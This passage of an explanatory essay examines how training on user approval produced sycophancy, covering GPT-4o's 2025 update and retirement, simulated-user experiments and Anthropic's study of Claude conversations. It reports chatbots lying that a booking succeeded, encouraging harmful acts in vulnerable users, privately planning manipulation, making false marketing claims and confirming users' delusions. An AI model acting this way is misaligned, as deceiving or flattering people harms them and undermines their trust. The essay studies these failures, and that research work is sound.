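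OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, puts more of the blame on feedback. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term reactions and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither post compares the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

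### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The evaluations mostly looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but none of the tests used to decide releases measured sycophancy. Some staff said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

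*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the answers of one version, known internally as "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

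Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the choice of HH. That made the A/B test a poor check on the training, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up will also tend to win a test that counts them. Daily returns might have been a more independent measure, but they were also higher for HH. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how long the test lasted, and it may have ended before users had time to tire of flattery.

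The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

Once everyone had HH, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a chat. On Monday it began fully rolling back the update, which took about a day.

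The people who complained weren't necessarily the ones who had liked HH in the A/B test, and they had different evidence. Someone in a test sees only the answers to their own messages, and praise for one's own idea can seem deserved. When people post their chats online, everybody can see that the model praises all of them as geniuses. This could explain the reversal without anyone having changed their mind, though it is only a guess.

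### Local user preference optimization

Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the company had reportedly been training on another kind of vote all along. ChatGPT sometimes gives a user two answers to the same message and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that it did this millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. People involved in the training called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

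At that rate, ChatGPT showed users as many comparisons in about a day as Singh and colleagues analysed from sixteen months of Chatbot Arena. Like Arena's votes, these choices already compare two responses, but they still favour whichever response appeals at a glance.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, it did far better than they had expected. Training on the signals also raised the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Engineers kept relying on them in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

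These sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't report how much weight users' choices had in training. If the article is right, those choices had been shaping the model for about a year before OpenAI added the thumbs reward.

Events after the rollback are consistent with this. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called "GG", which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Undoing the April changes therefore removed the worst of the flattery, but much of it had come from elsewhere.

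GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Several families have sued OpenAI. Cases collected this way can't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot, and OpenAI says the extent of AI's causal role is still unclear.

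### The research that came first

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, had already found a preference for agreement in the kind of data that companies use to train reward models. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature affected people's choices, as Arena later did for length and formatting.

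No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Training can magnify a six-point advantage. A feature that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56% adds $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ to the reward. If two kinds of answer start out equally common and differ only in this feature, the favoured kind becomes 92% of the output under the penalty formula used earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$.

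Real answers differ in many ways at once, and the effect on Anthropic's Claude 2 was mixed. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier model, going along with the wrong poet became less common. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the raters can't be the only cause.

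The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

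Crowd-workers who saw the same kind of choice also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were judging someone else's mistake. A user who holds the belief would probably find agreement more attractive.

Replacing users' votes with ordinary comparisons by paid raters would therefore reduce sycophancy only if those raters were better than users at resisting it. OpenAI also had warning of the problem, since it had listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

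### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It described the new model as less effusively agreeable. The change led to the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and gave paying users GPT-4o back. Altman told reporters that the company had "screwed some things up" in the rollout, but that only a very small percentage of people had intense relationships with a model.

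Over the next few months, OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT safer and warmer. In September it confirmed that it was sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

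When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January, it said that feedback from users who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had improved the newer models' personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This feedback differs from a thumbs-up because people explained what they missed and staff decided how to respond. But it came from a self-selected minority, and the new default reached everyone. Some users found the result overfamiliar, and their complaints led to the search that uncovered the goblins.

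OpenAI continued to use user feedback in training. In a December 2025 memo quoted by the Journal, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of Arena as an example. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether they are enough without knowing the weights.

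OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and justified this partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times refers to hundreds of millions of users, so the number of people still choosing GPT-4o could be several times higher.

Supporters of GPT-4o dispute what the 0.1% figure means. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article on their campaign, they objected that free users couldn't select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. The objection is fair, because usage depends partly on how easy a company makes a model to use, just as clicks on a song depend partly on its place in the list. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty could select GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option.

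### Flattery or considered judgement?

One interpretation of the protests is that flattery had misled people into becoming attached to the model, as it had misled them into giving thumbs-up ratings, but on a larger scale. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, draws on research into companion apps to interpret the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of lost capability. But people also grieve for things they were right to value, so their grief doesn't rule out good judgement.

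The other interpretation is that months of use had given people a considered view of the model. They had more to go on than someone clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and by February 2026 its supporters had had six months to compare it with GPT-5 and its successors. The press had also widely covered GPT-4o's flattery. Few supporters can have been defending HH, which lasted only a few days, and someone could dislike that version and still want GPT-4o back.

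*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

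*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts up to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The table shows the main reasons as a share of the posts that gave one, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
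| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Many of these reasons are considered and go beyond emotional attachment. Some aren't about the model's quality, though, since a person can object to losing a choice without thinking that GPT-4o gave better advice. The posts are also weak evidence about users in general, because people wrote them to win a campaign. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Wu also sorted its posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute.

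The September rerouting was close to a blind test. Some people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages, which suggests that they were responding to GPT-4o's behaviour and not just its name. The test was imperfect because OpenAI had announced the system earlier that month and users who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

Heavy use of ChatGPT is as ambiguous as retention was at Chai. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but the finding is still a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

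*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English responses to the model's withdrawal in August and found a large difference in how readily people expressed loss, as opposed to protest or humour. The strength of the grief therefore depended partly on who was using the model, so it isn't a simple measure of how good or manipulative the model was.

There is a fairly strong case that the core campaigners' preference for GPT-4o was a considered one. In October 2026, eight months after the model's retirement, people were still asking OpenAI to release its weights or at least preserve them. It is less clear how many people feel this strongly. The main petition had 23,930 signatures, but it had been collecting them since April 2025, and some signatories may since have stopped caring. A separate petition for open weights had 472 signatures, and just over thirty people attended a vigil outside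 OpenAI's offices in February.

Outsiders are also losing the chance to test GPT-4o against its successors. Developers can still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that these will shut down in January 2027. The most recent fixed version dates from November 2024, according to Wu. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's own GPT-4o. Outside researchers therefore already can't run the version people were using when they first protested.

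## Controlled experiments: what models learn from simulated approval

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o with and without its thumbs reward, but they can run similar experiments on small open models. Most of these experiments use simulated users, which are language models told to play a person and react to what the chatbot writes. Simulated users are cheap, aren't hurt by bad advice, and let researchers change one thing at a time, such as how many users want flattery.

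### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model whose safety training kept it well behaved in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated bad, then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They used the resulting model in the next round.

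The conversations came from four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do | To encourage it and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking system failed | To lie that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
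| Advice on a first risky act, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To play down the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. The speed of learning surprised the researchers, because their method relies on random variation in the replies to produce new behaviour.

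A result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps explain this. As in the business-plan example, training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor, which here is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among replies that show the behaviour divided by the average among replies that don't.

If the factor is 1.5, a behaviour that appears in 1% of replies rises to only 1.5% after one round. But the effect compounds when developers retrain on users' picks, and the behaviour reaches 37% after ten rounds.

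If the factor is below 1, training makes the behaviour rarer, so training on approval doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

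Williams and colleagues built their settings so that harmful replies would score higher. In the advice setting, the simulated users enjoyed the risky act and gave better ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a model learns when users reward harm, but almost no evidence about how often real users do so.

### When only some users reward it

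Most people probably wouldn't approve of a chatbot encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only a minority of users who would. The conversation openings described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and behave properly with everyone else. It also did this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

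Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language often stayed the same even when every user in training rewarded harm. When only 2% of users did so, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The benchmark questions presumably lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety data to the training and using another model to screen out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the manipulation only became subtler, or test scores improved while the behaviour did not.

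The chatbot could single out vulnerable users because their descriptions identified them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied only the share of such users, from none to half.

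The model then responded to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that half of the posters were. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters at fault that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. This rate was 34% to 36% after training without validation-seekers, and it rose by about three percentage points for every additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers.

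A model might clear more guilty people because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it recognises fault as well as before but has lowered its bar. To separate the two, let $H$ be the share of innocent posters it clears, $F$ the share of guilty ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

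where $d'$ measures how well the replies separate the two groups and $c$ measures how high the bar is. The original model cleared 61% of the innocent and 34% of the guilty, which gives $d' \approx 0.69$ and $c \approx 0.07$. Going from no validation-seekers to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. From that starting point, the model would clear about 79% of the innocent and 50% of the guilty. It still distinguished them at least as well as before, but it excused more people in both groups.

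Asking for honesty hardly helped. When guilty posters asked to be told if they were wrong, training still raised their chance of being cleared by 11 points, compared with 13 points for those who didn't ask. So users who don't want flattery can still get it because other users want it.

When the model could see each simulated user's goal during training, it mostly went back to targeting. It cleared at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, guilty or not, and became stricter with guilty posters who had other goals. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could do either, depending on how much it can infer about each user, and memory features give it more to infer from. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised the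 rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard sycophancy and empathy tests missed the change. Their experiment is one of the best controlled on the subject because it included a group without validation-seekers, which rules out the training method as the cause. But they used one family of simulated users and mostly one small model, and the results varied between training runs.

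### Winning customers, voters and followers

Companies also compete for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

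This training uses votes as a filter. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check facts. After the second kind of training, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
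| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| False claims in campaign messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

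The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. Its abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% comes from a 56.3% win rate, not a change in sales, and the two figures come from different versions of the training. The election figures come from two different models. The most striking result, a 189% rise in false claims on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's false claims fell.

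False claims also can't explain most of the models' success. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a percentage point, but its win rate was almost six points above 50%. The model must have won mainly by writing better or more enthusiastic pitches, with a few more false claims as a side effect. Human buyers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

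El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populist language and misleading sales claims rose again, but false campaign claims didn't rise on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou don't report results for a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing and not from the audience's preferences.

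### Experiments with real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating such an experiment with real users. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated answers from 21 chatbots. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these ratings in two ways, once on everyone's pooled ratings and once with a small adjustment for each person. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one given a written description of the participant.

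People preferred the versions trained on ratings to the original, scoring the personalised one 5.8 points higher and the pooled one 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. Both trained versions also wrote longer answers. Another language model, using ten-point scales, rated their answers 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity.

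Participants rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points of approval, and each extra point of specificity with 4.88. If these links are causal, added sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points of the roughly 7-point approval gap between the trained and untrained versions, and added specificity for about 2.2. Training on real approval made the model somewhat more flattering, but people seem to have liked its concrete answers more than its flattery.

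The comparison doesn't fully isolate people's preferences, because the training data also exposed the model to other chatbots' writing. But it is consistent with experiments that involved no model training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again than those who talked to a less agreeable one.

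Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and repeat the study. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, and sycophancy influenced their rankings about as much. This is some reassurance about using simulated users to measure average tastes, but they were poor stand-ins for particular people. They identified a participant's favourite model only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They also ranked the model that appeared first as best in 45% of trials and the one that appeared last in 7%, while real people slightly favoured the last.

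Simulated users also flattered the chatbot much more than people did and avoided sensitive subjects such as abortion. In conversations with real people, when either side became more flattering, the other tended to do the same in its next message, but the chatbot became less flattering when a simulated user became more so. A simulated test could therefore miss flattery that escalates over a long conversation with a person.

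Existing votes give a rough idea of how often real people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rated how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the winning answer agreed with the user more than its rival did 28% of the time, less 20% of the time, and equally in the rest. The gap was slightly larger in Anthropic's data and almost zero in a newer dataset, Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so much of the preference was for deserved agreement.

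That weakens the idea that people simply vote for flattery. But for moral claims that the researchers judged invalid, the gap in Arena was 23 percentage points, compared with 3 in Anthropic's data and −2 in Community Alignment. The gap seems to depend heavily on who votes and what the collectors ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these votes.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model that graded replies for values such as supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement ended up 3 points higher than when the grader rewarded the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

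### Changed behaviour and changed values

More flattery from a model shows a change in its behaviour, but not necessarily in its values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's values as the hidden positions behind its answers, and its stances as the positions it openly takes. Because only stances can be observed, they asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer was supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic. They treated a model's average stance on a topic as its value.

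The experiments tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, had a large and early effect. On immigration, a Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more neutral, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, became 15 points more supportive. In both cases, the model leaned the same way as its training data.

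The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this rarely changed the models' values. The better and worse answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and length, and seldom in the position they took, so the models had little to learn about positions. The researchers also wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points with one method and by 15 with another. A third method, which strongly penalized moving away from the starting model, hardly changed it.

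These results count against the claim that preference data alone rewrites a model's values. Most votes on ordinary answers probably contain too little disagreement about values to do so. But the paper's conclusion is worded too strongly, since its table shows that one method trained on a standard dataset raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, more than Alpaca's 15.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These versions behaved much like the finished products on tests of safety, cheating and difficult ethical choices. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models.

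Users' votes may still be harmful despite these two results. A company can use votes to choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that had the strongest effect. El and Zou's models changed this way, and OpenAI's goblins also spread through fine-tuning examples. Average stances can also hide sycophancy. If a model learns to agree equally with supporters and opponents of immigration, its average stance stays the same.

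The evidence is mixed on how far a change extends beyond the situations that training covered. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model encouraged drug use with 2% of users but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice, which looks more like a narrow learned exception than a general indifference to harm. But habits learned in one setting often carried over to others, as one would expect if training had changed something broader.

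The researchers also let one model write private notes before it replied. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes openly planned to manipulate the user for their own good. This could mean the model still aimed to help but had learned a distorted idea of what helps. The justifications could equally be rationalisations, since such notes don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

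Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the trained model from the Reddit experiment the same quarrels as told by a neutral observer. If the model still blamed the person at fault, approval would have changed what it tells that person but not its judgement of the quarrel. If it excused that person, the effect would look more like a change in values.

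## Claude: what users approved and what they regretted

Simulated users can reward bad advice without facing its consequences, but real users may act on it, and some return to the chatbot to describe how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in Claude 2. The results are the most direct evidence so far on whether people still approve of a chatbot's help after acting on it.

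### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The researchers call people "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Any of these can lead someone to do things they later regret, so the standard is close to reflective endorsement. But the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects.

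The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for code, leaving 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table shows how often severe cases occurred, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Typical example | Severe cases |
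|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's relatives or the intelligence services are spying on them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says that the user must leave | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a user's romantic messages word for word and says when to send them | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received moderate or severe ratings, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

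Claude seldom pushed people into any of this. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and Claude answered. It distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with what people already thought, and it rarely made things up. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

The rated sample contained 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than this average.

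The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users sent a message that Claude had written for them, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Ratings of such conversations were substantially below average. Ratings were also below average where users seemed to have acted on value judgements that weren't their own, but this result is shaky. The researchers couldn't find any genuine examples while developing this part of the classifier, and the classifier detected none in the 1.5 million unrated conversations.

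Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Some of these users had ended relationships, prepared public announcements or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

This last result matters most, because people can't regret an error they haven't noticed. Someone who sends a scripted message to an ex-partner may find out within the hour that it was a mistake, but someone who thinks their colleagues are spying on them may never get such a clear sign, particularly if they treat every odd event as further proof. If Anthropic asked both to vote again a month later, the first might well change their vote, but the second probably wouldn't unless somebody had corrected the belief. A low rate of regret is therefore weak evidence that advice was good, and weakest where the advice changed what the person believes.

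The contrast between messages and beliefs partly reflects how the researchers defined their categories. They counted regret as one sign that a message had gone against a user's values, and remarks like "you've opened my eyes" as one sign of a false belief. A person who tells Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The ratings can't measure how often people regret sending Claude's messages, because the count mostly leaves out people who were happy with the result. They do show that users can mark down harm they have noticed and still vote favourably when they haven't noticed it.

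### Other reasons for the higher ratings

Users may have liked the flagged conversations because Claude agreed with them or took over a decision. But the instructions given to Opus, the classifier, probably produced part of the gap in ratings. Under those instructions, a conversation counts as less serious if the user pushed back, and severe distortion of beliefs is described as a case where the user rarely or never does. People who argue with Claude are presumably more likely to click thumbs-down, so leaving many of them out of the flagged group would raise its rating even if nobody preferred distorted advice.

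Timing may explain a little more. Users gave a thumbs-up to 73% of the rated conversations in December 2024 and 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common over the year. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before (an invented figure), timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about one percentage point above that of other conversations. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, but they don't mention comparing conversations from the same month.

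The ratings are also hard to connect to particular replies. A user might click thumbs-up for a helpful last answer when the troubling one came forty messages earlier. Users didn't see alternative answers, so the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a more careful reply. Users also chose whether to rate, and Anthropic suspects that the ratings over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly.

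On 50 conversations that a person had also labelled, Opus gave the same severity 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable, but identifying rare events requires much greater accuracy. In the main sample, Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that label to one in 150 of the conversations it read, nearly two-thirds of those cases would be errors, and a test on 50 conversations would usually miss a problem of that size. Random errors can't explain the flagged group's higher ratings, though, because they would add ordinary conversations to the group and pull its rating towards the average.

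Even taken at face value, the ratings would have a limited effect if Anthropic used them only as a filter. Users approve of about four in five conversations, so one round of keeping only those could multiply the share of any one kind of conversation by at most $1/0.798 \approx 1.25$. Repeated rounds or a reward model could amplify a small difference much further.

The rise in flagged conversations over the year is consistent with approval feeding back into Claude, but it has several other possible causes. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so personal conversations may make up more of the remaining feedback. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but it was gradual and continued for months. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation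 of its models to the next.

Sharma and colleagues also found that in months when people talked more about mental health, more of those conversations were flagged, with a correlation of 0.92. This adds little, because any two things that rise steadily over fourteen months will be strongly correlated.

### The preference model

If users' votes directly shaped models, the model Anthropic uses to score answers should give higher scores to the kinds of answers users appeared to prefer. The researchers tested this on a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

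The researchers first had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a bad reply, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a conspiracy theory. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a small model instructed to give them. Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged whether each answer encouraged the distortion. They then used best-of-N sampling, letting the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of answers, up to all 32. For comparison, they simulated one preference model that always chose an answer encouraging the distortion if there was one, and another that always avoided such answers.

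Choosing from more answers with the real preference model didn't change the share of encouraging answers much, so the model hadn't learned to favor them to any great extent. This counts against the simple explanation that users approve of something, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the next Claude does more of it.

There are at least two explanations, because Sharma and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic trained this preference model on thumbs ratings. If it didn't, the votes didn't directly affect the model's scores. If it did, the rest of the training data may have offset their effect. Either way, the outcome depended on the company's choices, as it did when OpenAI decided to use thumbs ratings as a reward for GPT-4o.

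The result is only partly reassuring, since a preference model that doesn't penalize such answers won't remove the ones Claude already gives. Sonnet 4.5 had already finished training before this test, so any tendency that earlier preference models rewarded would be present in all 32 answers. Reinforcement learning can optimize considerably harder than choosing among 32 answers does, and might reveal a preference too slight to see here.

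The average also combines cases where the preference model had opposite preferences. In one of the paper's examples, an overwhelmed user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers recommend food first. The first gives firm orders and scores 0.838, while the second hands the decision back to the user and scores −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first answer would be preferred 73% of the time.

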